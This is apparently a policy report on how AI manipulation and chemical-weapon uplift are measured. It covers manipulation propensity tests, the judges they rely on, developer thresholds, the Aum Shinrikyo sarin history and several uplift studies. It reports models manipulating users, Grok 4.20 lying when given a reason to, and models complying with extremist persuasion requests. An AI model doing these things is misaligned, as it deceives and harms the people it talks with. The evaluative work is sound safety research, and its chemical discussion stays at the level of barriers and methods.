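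Measuring only efficacy can also mislead, because it doesn't show what manipulation adds. That requires comparing a version of a model that manipulates with a version of the same model that doesn't. The comparison between Gemini's two sets of instructions comes close, but the version given only a covert goal still hid its purpose and sometimes manipulated too.

### Whether a machine can recognise manipulation

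The propensity figures depend on the accuracy of the automated judge. It was right 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts. Akbulut and colleagues then tested it on a harder set, made up largely of borderline replies that an earlier version had flagged as manipulative. On that set, its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, measured against the answers of two people working from written definitions.

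People disagreed about the hard cases too. The researchers measured agreement on a small sample using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance). Agreement was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned something closer to the expert view, but it is at least as much a sign that nobody can reliably say whether a borderline sentence is manipulative. A warning that a policy will close hospitals may be fair comment or fearmongering, depending on facts that the transcript doesn't contain.

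The judge is more useful for comparisons. If the same judge scored two versions of a model, a large difference between their scores probably reflects a real difference in behavior, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Cheaper tests

Recruiting thousands of people takes time and money, and a developer may produce several versions of a model in a month. Fixed benchmarks, simulated users and tests of willingness are cheaper and need no human participants.

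A fixed benchmark gives every model the same situations and scores what it does. MACHIAVELLI has models play text-based adventure games and records how often they deceive, manipulate or seek power. DarkBench tests chatbots' answers for manipulative habits, such as flattery and tactics that keep people talking. Such tests are easy to repeat and can reveal bad habits that nobody asked for. But a model that betrays a character in a game may behave differently with a customer, and the tests don't involve a person who could be misled. Akbulut and colleagues consider benchmarks insufficient on their own because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view.

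Some tests keep the conversation but replace the human with a simulated user. One language model plays a person who has to make a decision, a second tries to influence that decision, and often a third judges the transcript. In Google DeepMind's version, the simulated people vary in how much they know and how strongly they resist. Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5 per cent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 22.3 per cent when given only a covert goal. Both figures are more than double those for real people, probably because simulated users behave differently in conversation. However, the conditions ranked in the same order as with real people, and the three most common techniques were the same. When Gemini was instructed only to help the simulated person decide, the figure was 1.9 per cent.

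Simulated users therefore seem good enough to show that one version manipulates more than another, but poor at showing how often real customers would encounter manipulation. They are even worse at showing whether manipulation works, because a simulated voter is a language model continuing a conversation, and it may change its vote when a real voter would not.

The choice of models can also affect the result. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations where GPT-4o played the human and judged the transcripts. Using the same user and judge makes the scores comparable. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might use a technique too subtle for GPT-4o to detect in either role.

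Tests of willingness measure whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful, regardless of its technique or success. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade simulated people on subjects ranging from controversial topics to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. An automated evaluator checked whether each model tried. When the team tested newer models for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme subjects such as radicalisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, though the team used no tricks to get round its safeguards.

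Testing whether a model will argue for terrorism gives direct evidence about its safeguards, since a model that refuses can't persuade anyone of it. It doesn't measure persuasive skill, because a model may agree and then argue badly. Willingness to argue for a harmful position also differs from a propensity to manipulate. A willing model could make its case using only true statements, while a model that refuses every extremist request could still use guilt to sell a subscription.

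### How developers reach a decision

Google bases its decision mainly on efficacy because its manipulation threshold concerns what people could do by misusing a model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company ran a study of 610 people in Britain, which was smaller than the one it later published. Of the participants, 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both more effective than the cards on most measures. They did not differ significantly from each other, and neither came near the alert level that Google sets below the threshold.

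A study of this size can miss a real improvement. If 100 initially opposed people talked to each model and about half changed sides, the shares who switched would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective than its predecessor.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only task was to help the user decide. Google DeepMind promised to keep monitoring this and to explore further safeguards. But the finding did not count towards the threshold, so a model could stay below the threshold even if it manipulated its users without being told to.

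Google also paid outside testers to run about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. They found few overtly harmful answers, which seems to conflict with the near-total compliance that Kowal and colleagues reported for the same model. The testers may have made different kinds of requests. A model can avoid overtly harmful statements in most answers and still agree to argue for a bad cause when asked.

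For the next model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the highest odds ratio for changes of belief as 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and puts it below the alert level. The card doesn't state the alert level, so outsiders can't tell how close 3.6 is to it. The figure also depends on what the company tests. A month later, Akbulut and colleagues published an odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. It is unclear whether that would have triggered an alert if Google had included finance in its safety test.

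Google may skip the assessment for smaller updates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card from September, says the model is unlikely to reach any level because Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none and the new model has no meaningful new abilities in the relevant areas. This avoids a costly study, but it leaves Google relying on general tests to detect whether a model has become more manipulative.

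xAI, the company behind Grok, used a much cheaper test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports how the model did at MakeMeSay, a game in which one model has to get another to say a codeword. It has 15 turns, may not say the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against an older and smaller Grok model, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4. Because the game is simple and Grok 4.20 played it badly, xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

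Doing badly at the game doesn't mean a model is bad at persuading people. Grok 4 did badly at it but was good at promoting conspiracy theories to real people in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. The game involves hiding a codeword from a language model, which has little in common with persuading a person.

xAI has a more informative result elsewhere in the same document, where it deals with loss of control. To measure lying, it put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie, asked separately what it believed, and compared the two answers. This distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake, which reading a transcript often can't do. Grok 4.20 lied in 27 per cent of cases and Grok 4 in 43 per cent. Deception is a form of manipulation, but the result plays no part in xAI's assessment of manipulation.

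### Harm that no experiment may cause

Google's threshold concerns severe harm, which no ethical experiment can cause its participants. Akbulut and colleagues therefore looked for much less serious outcomes. The funds and supplements in the study were fictitious, so participants could not lose more than a small bonus or take an unsafe supplement. An ethics committee inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the study. At the end, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had really happened, then had to pass a quiz to show that they understood.

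Extrapolating from a $1 stake to someone's life savings involves a lot of guesswork, and could overstate or understate the risk. People may be far more careful with a pension than with a small bonus, but those most at risk may be lonely, ill or in debt, and may have trusted the same chatbot for months. The researchers name mental health, companionship and romance as settings that still need study.

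Testers can let a model use its most harmful techniques on simulated users because no one gets hurt. Google DeepMind gave Gemini more aggressive instructions with simulated users than it considered acceptable with people. Simulation is therefore a good way to find out what a model will do in a dangerous situation, but it does not show how a frightened person would respond.

King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google is still working out how to test efficacy ethically when the stakes are higher, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Researchers could study harm that has already happened, for instance by asking fraud victims for their conversations with a chatbot. They would not have to manipulate anyone, but they would hear only from people who had noticed the fraud, and only after the model was in use.

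## What stands between chemical knowledge and a chemical weapon

A chatbot that manipulates someone does harm during the conversation, but someone who asks a chatbot about chemical weapons would still have to do most of the work before he could harm anyone. The case for using chemical knowledge as a trigger for regulation depends on how much of that work a model makes easier.

### What an attacker needs besides information

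Besides knowing what to make and roughly how, an attacker needs:

- materials, some of which governments control and suppliers watch
- practical skill, because written instructions leave out much of what a chemist learns at the bench
- safe handling, since anything that would poison the victims can poison the maker first
- production in quantity, which is a separate branch of engineering from making a little in a laboratory
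- a way to deliver the poison to people before it disperses or breaks down
- secrecy, possibly for months, from neighbours, relatives, suppliers and police.

These requirements make one another harder to meet. Careful work takes longer, which gives other people more time to notice it, and a larger attack requires larger purchases. Killing one person takes far less than killing a crowd, so an attacker with a single target may avoid several of these difficulties.

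The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) asked 15 experts to study the effects of AI. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names the need for tacit knowledge as a main reason few people have made chemical weapons. Chemists build up this know-how by solving problems, improving a process and scaling it up. The report also lists the need for access to materials, specialised equipment and supply chains.

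### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, came closer than any other private group to meeting all these requirements. It had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*. They interviewed key members at length, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

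The cult tried biological weapons first and failed. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* recounts that in 1990 the cult released a toxin near American military bases and the Imperial Palace, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. The anthrax it released in 1993 killed some pets and birds but injured no people.

The chemists of the Aum Shinrikyo cult succeeded in making sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 the cult attacked a residential district in Matsumoto, and eight people eventually died. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground. According to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, many of them lightly.

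The cult had planned something much larger. It built a plant to make sarin on an industrial scale, but the plant never worked as intended, and leaks made workers ill and brought complaints from neighbours. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. Two months later, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made a new batch. This sarin was impure and the cult released it crudely, which helps to explain why most of the people exposed survived.

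*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) studies the programme as a complex engineering effort. Engineering was the programme's greatest weakness. The cult knew what it wanted to make and had people who could make it, but it could not turn laboratory work into reliable production or keep the work hidden.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research on the cult, thought the case showed that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. He said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." If he is right, instructions help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, but only for someone trained to use them.

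The cult also had some luck that a group today could not rely on. Japan had no law against making sarin until April 1995, and after the Matsumoto attack the police spent months suspecting a local man whose wife was among the victims.

After the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). No attack on the scale they feared happened in that time. The Islamic State did use chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, but it controlled territory there and didn't have to hide as Aum Shinrikyo did. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about AI and terrorism. It is weaker evidence that AI will change nothing, because for almost all of that time no AI model was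 useful enough to consult.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and controls on materials

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical that someone uses to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin and whether or not it is on a list of known poisons. The OPCW's Director-General restated this rule in March 2026, in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from a toxin first found in a frog.

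Routine controls depend on lists of chemicals. Governments declare certain activities involving listed chemicals, OPCW inspectors check the declarations, and exporters need licences for many materials with both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, but it requires each state to pass laws to carry it out, and those laws apply to individuals, including terrorists. Suppliers add to these controls when they ask unfamiliar customers why they want an unusual product.

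According to Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024), 193 countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it. In July 2023 the OPCW verified that the last declared stockpile, in the United States, had been destroyed (OPCW, 2024).

The Convention can ban a weapon without anyone knowing where all the weapons are, because some may be undeclared. Of 26 questions that the OPCW had raised about Syria's declarations since 2014, 19 remained open in March 2026. In January 2026, inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but officials told them that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. The Syrian case is poor evidence about terrorists, because a government can frustrate inspectors in ways that a private group can't.

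### Which barriers a language model lowers

A language model helps most with the parts of the work that can be done in text. It can find scattered information, explain it at the reader's level, help someone plan and suggest why an attempt failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can supply some tacit knowledge, and that some experts therefore think they make weapons development somewhat easier than internet access alone does.

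A model that only converses cannot supply materials, and controls on those materials still apply. It can explain dangers and advise on production and delivery, but somebody still has to do the work, and the model cannot physically prevent an accident.

A language model could make a planned chemical attack easier or harder to keep secret. An attacker who consults a model may not have to recruit a chemist, so fewer people can betray him. But if he uses a company's chatbot, he leaves a record of his questions that the company may read.

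### Practical skill against patient advice

Someone baking bread for the first time can follow a good recipe and still produce a flat loaf. An experienced baker on the phone can ask how the dough looked, suggest a cause and say what to change. But the baker can't knead the dough for the beginner, who may not know which details to mention.

People who think practical skill is the main obstacle expect a chemical novice to stay stuck on the hands-on work. A novice can't easily tell good advice from a confident mistake, and a mistake might kill him. The case of Aum Shinrikyo supports this view, since even a rich group with trained chemists struggled once it moved beyond the laboratory. So does an assessment of OpenAI's Deep Research, a system from early 2025 that searches the web and writes reports. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), it made only modest gains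 in troubleshooting and tacit knowledge and still fell short of experts. However, that result is old for this field, and models have improved greatly since.

The opposing view is that much tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, and experts pass it on in conversation, as when a student describes what went wrong and the supervisor has seen it before. A model can fill the supervisor's role at any hour and for months, without losing patience or asking awkward questions. It can matter without replacing all of an expert's skill, because it is enough to help a few more people past the point where they would have given up. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* warns that even small reductions in these barriers could multiply what malicious people can do.

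Both sides can cite the cult as evidence. Its failures in production suggest that knowledge wasn't enough, but a handful of trained chemists enabled it to carry out deadly attacks without industrial production. If a model could substitute for such chemists, groups without them would gain the most.

The disagreement is about how much of what a novice lacks could be explained in words by an expert. Danzig's comparison suggests that experts could explain a larger share in chemistry than in biology. The person most likely to benefit is probably someone with some scientific training who can act on good advice but lacks specialist knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic write their lower thresholds with roughly this person in mind. Only uplift tests can show how much that person would benefit.

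### Designing new poisons on a computer

Discussions of AI and chemical weapons often begin with an experiment that Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They took a commercial system for designing medicines, not a chatbot, and set it to look for toxic molecules, which it normally avoids. Within six hours it had suggested about 40,000 potentially toxic substances, according to *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons* (Stickings, 2024). These included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the system predicted to be even more toxic.

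The system was not a language model, and the researchers neither produced nor tested any of the candidate molecules. They also withheld operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a system, but did not show that the molecules are as poisonous as predicted.

A list of candidate molecules would be of little use to most terrorists, because known poisons are deadly enough and there is no record of how to make a new one or how it behaves. A government might find the list more useful, because a new molecule could be missing from the lists that customs officers and inspectors work from, though using it as a weapon would still violate the Convention. The OPCW's experts want the organisation to use similar software to find such gaps first.

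The experiment therefore only weakly supports a capability trigger for chatbots, and most such triggers would not cover a narrow program like this one. However, a language model can operate specialised software of this kind on a user's behalf.

### Language models that run laboratories

Coscientist, a 2023 system based on GPT-4, planned reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. It was an early example of a language model with access to equipment. By 2026, the OPCW's experts were describing AI agents that pursue a broad goal for long periods and coordinate design, evaluation and improvement with little guidance.

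Two kinds of automated laboratory could carry out such plans. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's robots do the physical work. RAND researchers identified 15 such providers in 2025. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each new experiment based on the last result. Automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research in 2026, but companies had begun to sell standard components that make them easier to set up.

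The OPCW's experts point out that someone who combined design software with a remote laboratory could, in principle, have a complex molecule made without handling chemicals or lab equipment. Authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. This is the strongest reason to doubt that controls on materials and the need for practical skill will always stop people from making chemical weapons.

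The remote laboratory also adds an obstacle. Its owner holds the materials, knows who is paying and can keep a log of every instruction. A laboratory built for experiments also normally works with small amounts, so using one doesn't solve the problems of quantity and delivery. The protection this gives depends on whether providers check their customers and refuse suspicious jobs. Regulating these laboratories might give more protection than regulating the language model.

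### What the OPCW has said about AI

Stickings reported that in June 2024 Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, called AI a "high risk" that nobody could neutralise completely. That October, according to Defense News, his colleague Hong Li said that chatbots might make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for chemical weapons.

The more measured expert report of March 2026 finds that AI tools can reduce the time and expertise needed to plan chemical work. It also predicts that signs of misuse will increasingly appear in people's interactions with software, rather than in physical activity alone. The report is based on published research and 26 presentations, so it offers a judgement about where the technology is heading and does not measure how much any model helps an attacker.

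Eight of the report's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as processing declarations and training inspectors. Under others, the OPCW would monitor automated laboratories, warn software vendors about misuse and draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, welcomed the report and a new AI adviser post on Germany's behalf.

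The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and the report proposes no threshold for language models. It mentions testing for dangerous capabilities before release as a possible measure for vendors of chemical design software. This is close to a capability trigger, but it is not one of the 16 recommendations.

Governments have continued to raise the subject. In November 2026, Britain told the Convention's other members that AI could change "the nature and prevalence" of the threat (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). But the OPCW was short of the money it would need to hire AI specialists and monitor a fast-moving industry. The Russian state news agency TASS quoted the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, as saying that members had failed to pay about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget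 (*OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026). She had asked every division to pause its operational work from the start of December.

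## How chemical uplift is tested and what the tests found

Developers, the British government and a few outside firms have tried to measure how much AI models help with chemical work, which the OPCW's experts did not do. Their methods range from a multiple-choice exam for the model to weeks of laboratory work by novices. Only the simpler methods cover chemistry well. Models score highly on written chemistry questions, and people with chemistry degrees score higher with a model's help. But in a large study that compared a model with a search engine, non-experts did not plan chemical attacks materially better with the model. Trials of hands-on work, the strongest kind of evidence, come from biology.

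### Multiple-choice questions

The usual chemistry test is WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced and which also covers biology and cybersecurity. Because a test on how to make a chemical weapon would itself help attackers, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or is closely related to it, and removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls.

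The company Reflection tested its first open model, Beam, on WMDP-Chem in November 2026. Beam scored 62.4 per cent, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The other open models in the report scored between 58.6 per cent and 78.2 per cent, with GLM-5.3 scoring highest.

Random guessing would earn 25 per cent on average, so a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Beam's score therefore corresponds to knowing about half the answers, and GLM-5.3's to knowing about 71 per cent. With only 408 questions, each score has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows for four open models that scored between 64.6 and 76.5 per cent. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which came third in Reflection's comparison, is about five questions.

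*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that every frontier model it assessed scored significantly higher than human experts, who score 43.3 per cent. It interprets this as a sign of "widespread access to dual-use chemical knowledge". It also reports that several models rarely refused plainly harmful chemical questions. DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3 per cent of them and one Qwen model 1.3 per cent, while the small Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7 per cent.

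These scores don't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. The test leaves out the most dangerous knowledge, and the model only has to recognise the right answer among four. The questions are also separate, whereas chemical work is a series of steps in which one mistake can ruin the rest. If a process had ten steps and a model had a 78 per cent chance of being right about each, it would be right about all ten only 8 per cent of the time. Someone who noticed the mistakes and asked again would do better than that, but WMDP-Chem tests the model without a user.

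The human baseline is another reason for caution. Trained chemists can do lab work that a chatbot can't, so an exam on which every leading model outscores them probably measures breadth of recall more than practical ability. The questions have also been public since 2024, so some models may have been trained on them.

A low score would be more useful, because a developer could reasonably stop testing a model that scored close to 25 per cent. Such a model would lack the basic knowledge needed to give any serious help. Current open models score far above 25 per cent, so developers can no longer use this exam as a reason to stop testing them.

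### Beam and the marginal-risk argument

Reflection rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited". Under the Open Safety Framework, which the company applied, this means that a model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat beyond what comparable open models already allow. Its reasoning comes to this:

1. Beam knows no more about chemistry than other open models do.
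2. Anyone can already download those models.
3. Real-world obstacles outside the model still stand in an attacker's way.
4. Releasing Beam therefore adds little risk.

The argument is reasonable up to a point, since an attacker looking for an open model with chemical knowledge would do better with GLM-5.3. But it would hold equally well if every model in the comparison were dangerous. Reflection also says that Beam's chemical knowledge stays at the level of general, publicly available science. WMDP-Chem can't establish that, because it excludes everything more sensitive.

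The first step also rests on little evidence. Reflection reports only one exam score for chemical weapons, compared with four tests of knowledge, two tasks with software tools, a test of refusals and a trial with 20 people for biological weapons. For the exam, it took the answer letter to which each model assigned the highest probability, without letting the model reason first. Beam was built for reasoning, so its score may understate what it can do when allowed to reason.

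Refusals offer little extra protection. Reflection says Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over all kinds of harm, but people who download an open model can train the refusals out of it.

### Answers that experts grade

In a more demanding test, the model writes answers and experts grade them. In 2025 three experts graded the answers of Amazon's model Nova Premier to 120 biology prompts and placed the model below Amazon's threshold. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list this among ten earlier studies of uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They consider such expert probing good for discovering that a model can produce something dangerous, but not for showing whether it helps people in general more than public tools would.

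The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more on chemistry than most testers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. AISI wrote more than 280 private, open-ended questions for chemistry and the same for biology, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. It compared the models with people who had PhDs or similar experience, who scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology.

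AISI writes in its summary that models "have far surpassed PhD-level experts" in some areas of chemistry and biology, but it reports the two fields separately in its detailed results. In biology, models outscore the experts by up to 60 per cent, which implies a score of about 61 per cent. AISI describes chemistry as "fast catching up".

The distinction also matters for troubleshooting tests, in which the model has to suggest why an experiment went wrong. These tests are closer to the help a novice would need than factual questions are. AISI says every frontier model it tests now does better than human experts, who scored 38 per cent in chemistry and 44 per cent in biology. Its best-known figure, a lead of almost 90 per cent, uses the biology baseline. Other language models graded the answers, and AISI says it is still working out how to check their grading.

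AISI also had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, for one task each in chemistry, bacteriology and virology. Graders scored each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 meant that it lacked something essential. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected biology protocols could work. In a further study, also in biology, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for people with only the internet.

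All this is better evidence than WMDP-Chem that models can give useful scientific advice. It does not show that a novice in chemistry could follow the advice, because a novice, unlike a grader who knows the subject, often can't tell a good answer from a plausible mistake.

### Chemistry graduates with a model's help

Testers can measure how much a model helps people by having them answer test questions with and without it. Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, published such a result for chemistry alone on 28 October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of 600 questions that could arise in either legitimate research or misuse. Scale built it with advice from the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

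More than 30 models averaged about 50 per cent, and the best scored about 67 per cent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, roughly the training that Anthropic describes in its CB-1 threshold, scored about 32 per cent without a model and about 48 per cent with one. They gave about one and a half times as many correct answers with a model, but still did no better than the average model alone and considerably worse than if they had copied the best model's answers. Even people who know the subject can fail to get the full benefit of a capable model.

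The result is the most direct published sign that models help people with dual-use chemistry. But the announcement doesn't say how many people took part or what they could consult without a model, so readers can't tell how the model compares with a search engine. The participants also only answered questions, which is very different from making anything.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This avoids one weakness of WMDP-Chem. The benchmark also tests whether models identify questions that could serve a harmful purpose. They often did, but usually answered them anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a question was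 also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

### Amazon's study of attack plans

Gupta and colleagues went further and had people write plans for entire attacks. The team, from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, tested an unnamed Amazon model before its release. They report 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon, including 137 in chemistry, although the groups they list add up to 531.

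The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and checked the background of everyone who registered. Participants in the chemical part had to have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but not completed a degree in it. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they could hardly act on a model's instructions, and experts because they already knew enough to be dangerous without a model's help.

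Each participant received a fictional attacker and a goal of at least 100 casualties, then wrote a plan that ran from obtaining resources to delivery. The researchers divided the 137 people into three groups:

- 47 planned for one day with a search engine.
- 45 planned for one day with the model.
- 45 planned with a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second.

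The first day lasted six hours and the second four. To test whether the model helps people write a new plan, the researchers compared the 45 people who used it from the start with the 92 who began with a search engine. To test whether it helps people revise a plan they already have, they compared the third group's work before and after it had the model.

Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed, after supervisors had removed remarks that would have revealed it. Scientists judged whether each stage was accurate, complete and likely to work. Specialists in terrorism, organised crime or law enforcement judged whether the attacker would avoid the police and manage the non-scientific parts. Both groups also estimated how likely the whole plan was to succeed.

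### When a gain counts as material uplift

Gupta and colleagues say that a model gives material uplift if the gain on at least one of these measures is statistically significant and equal to at least 10 per cent of the scale. The same measure must meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones.

The scale for accuracy has 11 points and therefore spans 10, so the gain has to be at least 1 point. On a scale of probability from 0 to 100 per cent, it has to be at least 10 points. With invented figures for accuracy at one stage, the calculation goes like this:

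| | Average with a search engine | Average with the model | Gain | Significant? | At least 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plans | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Revised plans | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.7 | Yes | No |

The model has clearly helped people in both cases, but the revised plans have not improved enough to count as material uplift. A significant gain of 1.2 points in the revised plans would have shown material uplift on this measure alone.

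When a study tests many measures, at least one is likely to look significant by chance. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a result would count as significant only if the probability of it arising by chance, assuming the model had no effect, was below 0.125 per cent. The correction reduces false alarms but makes a real gain easier to miss.

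Requiring a model to pass both comparisons can also miss real help. A model that greatly improved new plans but added nothing to existing ones would not qualify, although it would help an attacker who used it from the start. Gupta and colleagues found that the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions for at least one kind of weapon. They take this as a reason to measure both, but it is an equally strong reason not to make a model pass both before it qualifies.

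### Expert-level help without material uplift

| Type of weapon | Participants | Ratings at expert level or above | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
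| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

In chemistry, 69 per cent of the ratings put the model's instruction at or above the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD. That was the highest share for any of the four kinds of weapon and far above the researchers' warning level of 10 per cent. Yet people who had access to the model did not produce materially better chemical plans.

The two results are compatible because the experts rated instruction only for work done with the model, so the rating can't show what the model added beyond a search engine. People may have found nearly as much online, or they may have received excellent explanations and failed to turn them into better plans. A developer that relied on the rating alone would have reported alarming results for all four weapons.

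In the chemistry tests, the non-scientific parts of people's plans improved by almost enough to count as uplift after they revised the plans with the model. The scientific parts showed no uplift. This could mean that the model was more useful for planning and avoiding detection than for chemistry.

The near miss is hard to interpret because nobody revised a plan with only a search engine. The people who received the model on the second day also had four more hours to work, and would probably have improved their plans somewhat without it. So the study may overstate how much the model helps with revision. The comparison of new plans doesn't have this problem, since both groups worked for one day.

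The study's estimates of success are less reliable than its comparison of groups. Gupta and colleagues took their thresholds from a database of past plots, including 387 chemical cases in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. An agent was released in 214 of the 387 (55 per cent), and 11 (about 3 per cent) led to 100 or more casualties. The success estimates for chemical plans made with the model were well below 55 per cent but above 3 per cent.

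Neither comparison is very informative. Most of the past attacks hurt fewer than 100 people, and smaller attacks are probably easier to carry out than those the participants had to plan. About one in twenty chemical releases in the database led to 100 or more casualties, but the scientists who graded the plans thought mass casualties were about as likely as delivery. The other panel put the chance of delivery at 23 per cent, twice the scientists' figure. Such numbers may help to rank the plans, but they aren't good estimates of what would happen.

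Amazon also ran the study on its own model and helped choose the thresholds. The blinded grading limits how much this could have influenced the result, and the company reported uplift for radiological weapons, which was not in its interest. After Amazon trained the model further and adjusted its filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in tests.

Nobody could carry out the plans, so experts had to guess which would have failed. The test also covered only a day of planning, not the weeks in which things go wrong and a model could suggest corrections. People who worry about tacit knowledge expect a model to help most at that stage. The absence of material uplift is good evidence that this model gave a partly trained person, planning on paper for a day, little help beyond a search engine, but much weaker evidence that it would give little help to someone with a laboratory and months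 to work.

Some planning studies compare one model with another. Reflection asked twenty people without scientific training to plan a task in biology. Ten had five hours with Beam, and the other ten had five hours with Kimi K3. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total. The trial can suggest whether Beam helps more than a model that people can already download, but it can't measure uplift over a search engine because every participant had a model.

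### Hands-on trials

The best way to learn whether a model helps with practical work is to have novices do the work. Of the ten earlier uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues list, nine dealt mainly or entirely with biology and one with several types of weapons. The largest hands-on trial among them was in biology.

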